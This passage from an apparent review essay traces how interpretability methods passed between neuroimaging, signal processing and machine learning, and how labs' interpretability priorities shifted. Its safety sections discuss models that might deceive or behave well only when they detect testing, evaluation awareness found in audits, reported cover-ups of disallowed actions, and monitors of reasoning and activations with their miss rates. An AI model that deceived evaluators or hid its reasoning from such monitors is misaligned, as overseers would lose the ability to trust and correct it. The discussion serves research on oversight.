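Saliency maps became popular in computer vision, so this result fits the idea that researchers there forgot older work. It doesn't show that they neglected neuroimaging, because neuroimaging is not among the foundations. The areas in medicine, physics and economics stood apart in the early years, and Cunningham and Greene describe them as later applications of explainable AI. If any of these areas include neuroimaging papers, that description would reverse the order of events, since some of those papers supplied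 methods before explainable AI had a name.

Their measure is also poorly suited to detecting a borrowed method. It divides the number of citations from one area to another by the number possible, which is 5,000 for areas of 100 and 50 papers. If 20 papers in the first area each cite five in the second, the score is 2 per cent. The score is the same if all 100 cite one classic paper and nothing else, but it falls to 0.5 per cent if that classic belongs to an area of 200 papers. A method can pass between fields through a single paper, as the pattern formula did, and barely raise the score.

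Another limitation is that a neuroimaging paper outside Jacovi's collection could enter the network only if it was linked to at least two papers in the collection. The papers that explainable AI researchers had most completely forgotten were therefore the least likely to be counted.

Groupings based on citations can also depend heavily on how a database records references. Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026), in *Multiplex coupling*, grouped more than 3,000 articles on explainable AI by the works they cite. Their database, Scopus, often lists the same work in several forms. After they merged these variants, the new groups hardly matched the old ones, scoring 0.09 on an index where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement. Articles with similar references were also hardly more likely than others to share keywords (correlation 0.04), so shared citations are weak evidence of a shared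 subject. Cunningham and Greene used a different database, and their groups may be more stable, but the exact borders of their 435 areas need the same caution.

### What researchers publish and practitioners use

Counting papers by topic avoids the problem of citations. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined papers from 2023 and 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. They used a keyword search and a language model to find 617 papers on explaining models, then had the language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each.

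The model classified 31 per cent of the papers as work on concept-based explanations, a category that includes sparse autoencoders. Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 19 per cent, and feature attribution and saliency maps for 18. The categories overlap, because many papers on sparse autoencoders also count as mechanistic. The gap between the last two categories is too small to rank them reliably, since it amounts to about six papers and the researchers disagreed with three of the 25 model answers they checked by hand.

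In the 2010s, gradient-based saliency was the dominant way to explain image classifiers. In 2023 and 2024, the methods that most resemble brain maps made up 18 per cent of the work at these conferences. The largest category, at 31 per cent, includes a method with a documented origin in vision science and signal processing. The topic shares don't measure how many of the researchers knew of that origin.

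Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had tried to explain a model, and found a different pattern in practice. Twenty-four respondents (70.6 per cent) had used feature attribution, and between them they named 16 different techniques. Even if the 34 had been a random sample, the true share using feature attribution could plausibly lie between about 54 and 83 per cent. They were probably not typical either, since people who had found explanations useful may have been keener to answer.

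About half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and nearly as many because it was popular. Only 29.4 per cent mentioned rigorous research behind the method. Almost a quarter either had not checked whether the explanation matched the model or had assumed that it did. Neuroimaging's experience with misleading maps is therefore still relevant to people who use attribution, even though fewer researchers at the main conferences now work on attribution.

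Database searches make the field look much smaller. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science, a large index of academic publications, found 9 papers from 2023 and 23 from 2024. A search for "explainable artificial intelligence" found 1,963 from 2024 alone. By comparison, 19 per cent of Moshkovitz and colleagues' 617 papers is about 117, from only three conferences in the same two years. The definitions differ, but the search that found 32 papers clearly missed many others.

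*Unboxing the Black Box* gives two reasons. Some authors do mechanistic work without using the term, and much of the other work appeared on blogs and forums that such databases do not cover. PubMed, a medical index, had the opposite problem, since most of its results concerned mechanisms in medicine rather than in neural networks.

### What the landmark papers cite

A paper's references are more direct evidence than these counts. The table compares seven works on methods that have counterparts in brain research or signal processing.

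| Work | Where it appeared | Links to the other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Mørch and colleagues, 1995 | IEEE International Conference on Neural Networks | Uses PET data and cites *Optimal Brain Damage* from neural network research |
| Simonyan and colleagues, 2013 | ICLR 2014 | Does not cite the PET paper |
| Bach and colleagues, 2015 | *PLOS ONE*, a general science journal | Two of 60 references are neuroimaging papers, and none is about EEG |
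| Kindermans and colleagues, 2017, on patterns | Preprint | Cites Haufe and colleagues, with whom it shares an author |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | NeurIPS | Cites no work on neuroimaging statistics |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023, on sparse autoencoders | ICLR 2024 | Cites Olshausen and Field, a paper on sparse coding algorithms and a textbook on recovering sparse signals |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Anthropic's online series Transformer Circuits Thread | Thanks Olshausen for comments |

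Both works on sparse autoencoders acknowledge a link to sparse coding. The links to brain imaging are less consistent, and the clearest, in Kindermans and colleagues' paper, involves someone who had worked in both fields. These are famous papers about methods where a link seemed likely, so the proportion with a citation can't be applied to interpretability papers in general.

Venue only partly explains who overlooked a paper. Haufe and colleagues published in *NeuroImage*, as did Kjems and colleagues with their 2002 sensitivity maps, and computer vision researchers had little reason to read that journal. But Mørch and colleagues presented their saliency maps at a neural networks conference. By 2013 their paper was eighteen years old and belonged to an earlier generation of neural network research, so it may have been overlooked more because of its age than its subject.

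Once a few papers become the standard references, later researchers tend to repeat their omissions. The ten computer science works that the computer science papers in XAI-Scholar cite most include the papers by Simonyan and colleagues, Zeiler and Fergus, Bach and colleagues, and Sundararajan and colleagues. A newcomer who traces saliency maps back through the usual references will soon reach Simonyan and colleagues, whose references do not lead to the PET study.

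In its history of interpretability, the survey by Barez and colleagues includes Minsky and Papert's 1969 analysis of what simple networks can compute and Elman's 1991 use of principal component analysis to track a recurrent network's internal state as it processed a sentence. For sparse autoencoders, it credits Olshausen and Field's work on natural images and a 2000 paper by Lewicki and Sejnowski.

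The survey's history includes no brain-imaging studies. Its account of probes begins with language research and leaves out the years neuroscientists had already spent arguing about what decoding proves.

### The charge of forgetting

In their chapter on the history of explainable AI, Hansen and Rieger called research on interpreting deep networks "somewhat myopic". They blamed the pace of publication, which leaves researchers little time to read older work or follow other fields.

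Hansen and Rieger's most detailed example comes from expert systems rather than brain imaging. A 1993 review listed five requirements for a good explanation: it should be faithful to what the system does, be understandable to the user, give enough detail to justify the decision, take few resources to build, and take few resources to run. In 2016 Zachary Lipton published an influential discussion of what interpretability means, which listed aims that Hansen and Rieger consider closely related to the first three requirements. They describe Lipton as unaware of the review. They say the same of Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who in 2017 called for testing explanations with human users, a topic that a workshop paper had already addressed in 1990.

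Both cases show that researchers repeated earlier work. They are weaker evidence that the later researchers did not know of it, since Hansen and Rieger include no statement from those researchers. Not everyone had forgotten the neuroimaging research, as Hansen and Rieger note that the distinction between filters and patterns had reached deep learning.

Hansen was also well placed to notice what others had missed, having co-authored many of the brain-imaging papers in the chapter's bibliography, including 1994 work on PET data and 2001 work on combining brain maps. This gives Hansen an interest in the argument. It also suggests that such knowledge survives when someone who has worked in brain imaging brings it to the attention of interpretability researchers, as happened with the pattern formula.

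### Two communities studying language models

Researchers can overlook each other's work even when they study the same systems at the same time. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that both tried to explain language models. The older one, in computational linguistics, held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and the field's main conference, ACL, gave interpretability its own track in 2020.

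Until mid-2023, the mechanistic interpretability community shared most of its work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some members opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities, while others wanted closer contact with universities. Many computational linguists did not know the community existed, and their absence from the forums may have looked like a lack of interest.

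Mechanistic interpretability researchers and computational linguists usually relied on sources that left out much of the other group's work. In popular guides to mechanistic interpretability, the reading lists on language models began with papers from 2021 or 2022. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Neel Nanda's guide traced activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. When mechanistic researchers began submitting to academic conferences, computational linguists complained that the submissions reinvented known tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper ignored about five years of research, including better baselines.

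Many of these complaints come from social media posts by one side. *Unboxing the Black Box* gives the other side's reply that its detailed accounts of mechanisms offered deeper insight than earlier work. Both sides may be right, since an old method can produce a new result. The critics are correct about activation patching, where the dispute is easier to settle because it concerns dates.

Contact has since improved. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, and established computational linguists now speak at mechanistic interpretability meetings. But when Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024, mechanistic researchers still preferred general machine learning conferences and their own workshops to the linguists' venues. One community lost track of where activation patching came from after only two years of separate publishing, so neither is likely to have kept track of PET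 research from the 1990s.

### Attribution methods in brain imaging

Neuroimaging also borrowed methods from neural network interpretability, on a much larger scale. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2023) reviewed how more than 300 neuroimaging papers explained their models. GradCAM and related methods were the most common, followed by SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs according to how much each adds in different combinations. Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion came next. Guided backpropagation, LIME (which fits a simple model around a single prediction), plain gradients, DeepLIFT and SmoothGrad completed the top ten.

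Machine learning researchers had developed or popularised all ten methods. Neuroimaging researchers had already used one of them, plain gradients, for sensitivity maps in 2002, but the 2023 review presents plain gradients as one of many general tools for deep networks and describes them as declining.

These figures show how often methods were used but not how well they worked. Rahman and colleagues note that studies often used several methods only as baselines. They also found that studies usually validated their maps informally, by intuition or agreement with earlier results.

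Aria and colleagues' analysis suggests the same. In one of their groups, the articles share references to GradCAM and the image networks it explains. These articles were unusually common in six subject areas, including one on magnetic resonance imaging and brain tumours. When Aria and colleagues varied the settings of their analysis, only three of the six links remained, including the one to brain imaging.

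Some of the transfer went through shared authors, whose names document a route that reference lists often leave unclear. Müller and Samek, who helped develop relevance propagation, co-authored a 2019 paper in *Frontiers in Neuroscience* that applied recurrent networks to neuroimaging data. In 2022, they and Lapuschkin contributed to a *NeuroImage* study of the ageing brain.

An argument that began with Haufe and colleagues' analysis of brain recordings passed into deep learning through Kindermans and colleagues, then returned to neuroimaging as a finding about neural networks. Rahman and colleagues advise caution with relevance propagation partly because, they write, Kindermans and colleagues showed that the method fails to give the theoretically correct explanation even for a linear model, though whether it fails depends on what the explanation is for.

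Brain-imaging researchers, too, can overlook older work in their own field. Rahman and colleagues recommend combining explanations from several models and methods, and they describe the lack of an agreed way to put maps on a common scale as an open problem. Hansen and colleagues had proposed a simple solution in *NeuroImage* in 2001 so that researchers could average maps from different methods, although an early proposal doesn't by itself settle the matter.

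### What a missing citation cannot prove

The history of that warning shows why direct citations are an unreliable guide to where an idea began. Someone who checked only whom Rahman and colleagues credit for it would conclude that it came from machine learning.

How much a missing citation reveals depends on how reliably researchers cite what they use. Suppose that borrowing and independent rediscovery seem equally likely at first. Suppose also that researchers who borrow a method cite its source 80 per cent of the time, and that those who find it independently still cite the earlier work 10 per cent of the time, because they come across it later. A missing citation then has a probability of 20 per cent under borrowing and 90 per cent under rediscovery. The probability of borrowing falls from 50 per cent to

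0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 18 per cent

If borrowers cite the source 40 per cent of the time, the same missing citation lowers the probability only to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9), or 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the actual rates for interpretability. Those probably differ between journal articles, whose reviewers can ask for missing references, and forum posts, which have no reviewers.

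Knowing whether Simonyan and colleagues had heard of the PET maps would not settle how their method came about. They could have picked up the idea of differentiating a classifier's output from people who knew the maps, without ever hearing of the maps themselves. They could also have known the maps well and still derived their own from a linear classifier, as their paper does, without using anything from the earlier study.

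## Effects on AI safety research priorities

In 2020, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps of photographs. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that machine learning was then largely about images. At ICML that year, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any computational linguistics conference. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, also studied image classifiers, but he wanted to know how their parts worked together and needed a name for this kind of research.

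### Why Olah chose "mechanistic"

The word "mechanistic" appeared in March 2020 in the first article of the *Distill* series on circuits, which aimed to explain neurons "in terms of their weights". Olah has since confirmed more than once that he coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods.

Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) describes how Olah's group read a network's weights and found that a car detector responds to activity in wheel detectors below the car, combined with other signals. A saliency map of a car might highlight the wheels, but it would not show whether the network has a unit for wheels or just responds to dark curves. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which he founded with Olah and others after leaving OpenAI.

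Olah's approach only partly abandoned the assumption that maps localise function. Circuit analysts stopped asking which part of the image mattered, but they still expected a function such as wheel detection to have a particular place in the network.

The research began before the failed sanity checks of saliency maps, so the failures can't have started it. Amodei dates the early work on vision neurons to 2014, and Olah and colleagues published on feature visualisation in *Distill* in 2017, a year before Adebayo and colleagues' paper on the checks. The failures may have influenced the choice of name and made other researchers more receptive. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention growing scepticism about saliency at the time and cite Adebayo and colleagues, among others, but Olah's reported statements document only a wish to be distinguished from saliency.

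### The case for looking inside

The safety argument for studying models' internals is that training rewards good outputs without specifying the mechanism that produces them, so a model might learn to deceive people. Such a model could behave well whenever it suspects a test, and its developers would then learn little from its behaviour. Amodei compares relying on that behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. A model's internal processing should be harder to fake than its answers, so researchers should examine that processing.

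Safety researchers have a reason to want more than saliency maps, even ones that pass every sanity check. Integrated gradients, for example, uses only the slope of the output between the baseline and the input. If an honest model and a deceptive one have the same outputs throughout that region, their maps will be the same. Only a method that uses the models' activations or weights could tell them apart. This may have been one of Olah's motives, but Saphra and Wiegreffe do not report it.

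The argument also depends on researchers being able to interpret internal evidence more reliably than behaviour, and much of the later disagreement is about whether they can.

### Grants, training and laboratory teams

Many of the people who joined the field came from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models posed an existential risk. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS) as a key entry point for these newcomers since 2021. They also report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, gave "millions" in research grants, and they name Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute as funders. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the total at tens of millions of dollars. Both figures are imprecise, and the larger one may include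 spending by companies.

Anthropic's founders made mechanistic interpretability a central part of the company from the start and focused it on language models. By 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also had interpretability teams. Computational linguists increasingly adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability" for their own work. Saphra and Wiegreffe half-jokingly attribute this partly to students needing advisers and funders needing people to fund.

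The money and staff help explain when sparse autoencoders became popular, which the method's history alone can't explain. Sparse coding dates from 1996, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite computational linguists who were using sparse representations in 2018. The surge came only after Anthropic published its results in 2023, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven follow-up works from 2024. The tool came from signal processing, but how many people adopted it depended on a community with grants, a training programme and a shared interest in Anthropic's work.

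### Google DeepMind compares autoencoders with probes

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training data. Linear probes on the model's activations did better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one tool among several.

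This could happen, for example, if the signal is spread across many directions. Suppose that ten directions each carry the signal plus independent noise with the same variance as the signal. The correlation with the signal is 0.71 for a single direction and 0.95 for the average of all ten. A probe can combine weak evidence from all of the activations, while a classifier restricted to a few features cannot use most of it. An autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction may also lose some of the signal.

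The result bears on the assumption that the sparse features an autoencoder finds are the units in which the model represents information. If the autoencoder had found the units for harmful intent, one would expect a classifier built on them to work well on new kinds of prompt. The classifier's failure is only weak evidence against this assumption, because the probe was trained for exactly this task and the autoencoder was not. The probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe found.

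In this case the causal link is well documented, because the team cited the comparison, along with parallel work, as its reason for the decision. The test came from the machine learning practice of requiring a new method to beat a simple baseline.

### An MRI for AI

A month later Amodei argued for more investment in interpretability. He described the goal as an "MRI for AI", a checkup with a high probability of finding tendencies to deceive or seek power, flaws that let users bypass safeguards, and other problems. He expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

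Amodei cited recent progress as evidence. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and had begun to trace how features combine. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Texas and then answers Austin. In a separate exercise, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to identify it. Some of the teams that succeeded had used interpretability tools.

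Amodei also describes sparse autoencoders as "an existing technique from signal processing" and traces the idea of superposition to compressed sensing. His essay uses neuroscience mostly as a comparison. He likens some artificial neurons to the "Jennifer Aniston" neurons reported in human brains, and invites neuroscientists to join the field because data are much easier to collect from artificial networks. He does not discuss the trouble neuroimaging researchers had with misleading maps. He uses the scanner as a metaphor for the goal, and nothing in the essay suggests that experience with real scanners led Anthropic to adopt that goal.

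The metaphor brings back the assumption that a map can localise a fault. A checkup must also detect what is missing from the map, and Amodei concedes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. A map of thirty million would cover at most 3 per cent of them. Korznikov and colleagues also showed on artificial data that autoencoders tend to find common features first, so a rarely active feature for deception would be one of the easiest to miss.

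Amodei advises developers not to train a model on interpretability results, because the model might learn to appear aligned when examined with interpretability tools. Even repeatedly using the results to adjust training would slowly leak information into the model. This advice closely resembles the neuroimaging rule against using the same data for selection and measurement. However, Amodei explains it through machine learning's own separation of training and test sets, so the idea need not have come from brain imaging.

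### Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection

The sharpest public attack followed in May, when Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour, and blamed a "flawed foundational assumption". They doubt that researchers can reduce a very large network to mechanisms simple enough for a person to grasp. They want AI researchers to study higher-level patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without following every molecule.

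This objection would apply even if someone found the correct dictionary for a sparse autoencoder, because people may still be unable to predict what a network will do from a list of a billion correct parts. Similarly, Jonas and Kording had exact data on a microprocessor's 3,510 transistors, but their analysis did not explain how the chip worked. Engineers do understand microprocessors, though, through intermediate levels such as adders and registers. So the example counts against particular methods of analysis more than against the hope that a network has understandable parts.

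Representation engineering, the approach Hendrycks prefers, is more closely linked to brain imaging than circuit analysis is. In 2023 Andy Zou, Hendrycks and colleagues presented it as drawing on cognitive neuroscience. They modelled one procedure, linear artificial tomography, on a brain scan. The researcher chooses stimuli, records the network's activity and fits a linear model. This is decoding, which raises the old question of whether the network uses what the linear model finds. Zou and colleagues also changed the activations to test for effects on behaviour, which can't be done with scans alone. Belinkov criticised their paper for overlooking earlier research.

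Hendrycks and Hiscott also cited DeepMind's March decision as evidence. In the newsletter version of their essay, they wrote that the company had given lower priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole, but in the AI Frontiers version they referred only to sparse autoencoders, which is accurate. The essay came too late to have influenced that decision, and whether it affected later ones is conjecture.

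### From high reliability to useful monitors

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. He withdrew both beliefs in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), a reply to Amodei written in a personal capacity. Nanda agrees that a deceptive model could tell its developers whatever they want to hear. But he objects that people notice the flaws in behavioural tests and then hold interpretability to a lower standard, even though superposition and the errors of current tools also rule out very confident conclusions from interpretability.

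Proving that something is absent is especially hard, because a researcher who finds no deception circuit may have missed it. A reader of Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another reader objected that the understood part could still carry unwanted information, for example in the exact strengths of autoencoder features whose meanings differ slightly from what researchers think.

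Nanda recommends combining several imperfect methods. Two monitors, one of a model's written reasoning and one of its activations, might each miss 10 per cent of dangerous cases. Together they would miss only 1 per cent if their errors were independent, but the second would add nothing if both missed the same cases. Even a 1 per cent miss rate would fall short of Nanda's tentative standard for high reliability, a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He also thinks that monitoring written reasoning is probably an easier gain than interpretability for early powerful systems.

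In December 2025 the team made this outlook its programme. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team chooses problems that matter for safety, prefers those where interpretability researchers have an advantage, and measures progress by results on testable tasks.

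In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. The model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed activation directions associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often.

The intervention tested whether the model uses this information, which a probe does not do, and it did not require a complete list of features. DeepMind's new programme was therefore still consistent with a lesson from neuroscience, that decoding information from a system does not show that the system uses it. But Nanda attributes the change to a result from another AI laboratory, not to neuroscience.

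### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic took longer to move away from seeking full explanations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to decompose networks into interpretable components and describe how these interact. Over the previous year it had shifted towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways to study a model's thinking at different levels. A complete account of the mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was working better.

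Lindsey's other reasons concern the models. In April 2025, Amodei had written that nobody had solid real-world evidence of AI deception or power-seeking. By December 2026, Lindsey could cite cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators needed to know what a model had been "thinking" when it acted, and its written reasoning was becoming a poorer guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

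Anthropic's team narrowed its aims while the need for interpretability was growing. This meant giving up, at least for now, on a full account built from small parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott's position also involves giving that up, but narrowing the aims did not mean accepting their conclusion that the mechanistic approach had failed.

The newer tools also drop the assumption that sparse parts are the real parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn an activation into a written description and another to turn the description back into the activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, as in a sparse autoencoder, but the intermediate code is ordinary text instead of a list of feature strengths, so nothing has to be sparse or add up linearly.

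Good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true, because the two models train together and could in principle develop a private code in which words don't have their usual meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not directly reward faithful explanations, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence, so the 2027 goal is still some way off.

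Another Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, now uses a method from the saliency era. The lens reads out the concepts in an intermediate layer by averaging gradients over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that computes the gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, an idea they credit to an earlier variant called the R-lens. Saphra and Wiegreffe list relevance propagation among the methods that dominated in 2020, when Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, coined his term.

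The improved lens also sorts activations into clusters and averages the gradients within each one, as Rasmussen and colleagues did with brain scans in 2012. Rasmussen's group wanted to stop gradients of opposite sign from cancelling, whereas Ayonrinde and Lindsey mostly use the clusters to discard positions with very noisy gradients. Their update mentions no earlier work on clustering gradients, so they seem to have rediscovered the idea independently.

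### Were sparse autoencoders solving the right problem?

Cammarata, one of the original circuits researchers, poses a more radical challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he and others misread the evidence for superposition, the idea that made sparse autoencoders seem necessary. In the best-known example, a car feature appeared to spread into dog neurons, as if it were stored there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the structure needed to support superposition.

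Cammarata's alternative is that neurons grow by extending into related material. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the mixture arbitrary. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image network from the circuits work, keeping its size and training data but adding later improvements in architecture. Almost none of the original network's last-layer neurons were interpretable, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the retrained network.

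In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Roughly 90 per cent of these sides had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study of a much smaller model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

These figures are preliminary, and Cammarata says they depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job. The two studies are not directly comparable because the tools have changed along with the models. Heap and colleagues found describable features in random networks, so a neuron that is easy to describe is not necessarily a real unit of computation. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) go further by examining neurons' roles in circuits and comparing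 neurons with random directions. They conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable.

If Cammarata is right, this is the clearest case in which a borrowed idea affected research priorities. Researchers who believed in superposition saw interpretability as a compressed sensing problem, for which signal processing already had theory and methods. They then spent years improving autoencoders meant to untangle the original network. Signal processing's influence on this choice of method is documented, but the claim that the choice was a serious mistake remains Cammarata's hypothesis. His results alone would not establish it, since autoencoders might still find useful combinations of clean neurons.

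### Other explanations for the changes

Failed sanity checks explain less of this than one might expect. Heap and colleagues published their test of autoencoders on random networks in 2025, but DeepMind's researchers gave their own comparison with probes as the main reason for their decision. Korznikov and colleagues published their tests in 2026, after both of DeepMind's announcements. Those tests could have influenced Anthropic, but Lindsey mainly cites difficulty, recent incidents and the need for monitoring.

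The move from vision to language is better documented as a cause of changes in research priorities. Amodei recounts that Anthropic's researchers found some interpretable neurons in language models, quickly discovered that most neurons were not interpretable, and only then took up sparse autoencoders. The move also weakened the original reason for the name "mechanistic interpretability", because circuit analysis differed clearly from the usual methods in computer vision but much less from those in computational linguistics. Mechanistic researchers later returned to gradient-based attribution.

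The effect of compute and staff on the choice of method is mostly conjecture. Finding 30 million features takes far more computation than training a probe, and Anthropic needed an AI system to label them, so large companies had an advantage in this work. DeepMind's researchers emphasised how well the methods performed, though it would also make sense for a team to drop a method that needed more computation than one that beat it. Amodei argued that academics could do much interpretability research without huge computing resources. Staff matter more directly at Anthropic, where Lindsey reports that the team has put significant effort into investigating incidents. Those researchers have less time to develop a complete theory of how networks work.

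Commercial need is easier to document as a reason for funding interpretability than as a reason for choosing one method over another. Amodei said he hoped interpretability would give Anthropic an advantage in industries where customers want explanations, and mentioned mortgage decisions, which the law can require lenders to explain. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, about an acquisition or partnership. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. OpenAI was therefore considering paying for research that promised to make full explanation easier at about the time Anthropic was turning away from it.
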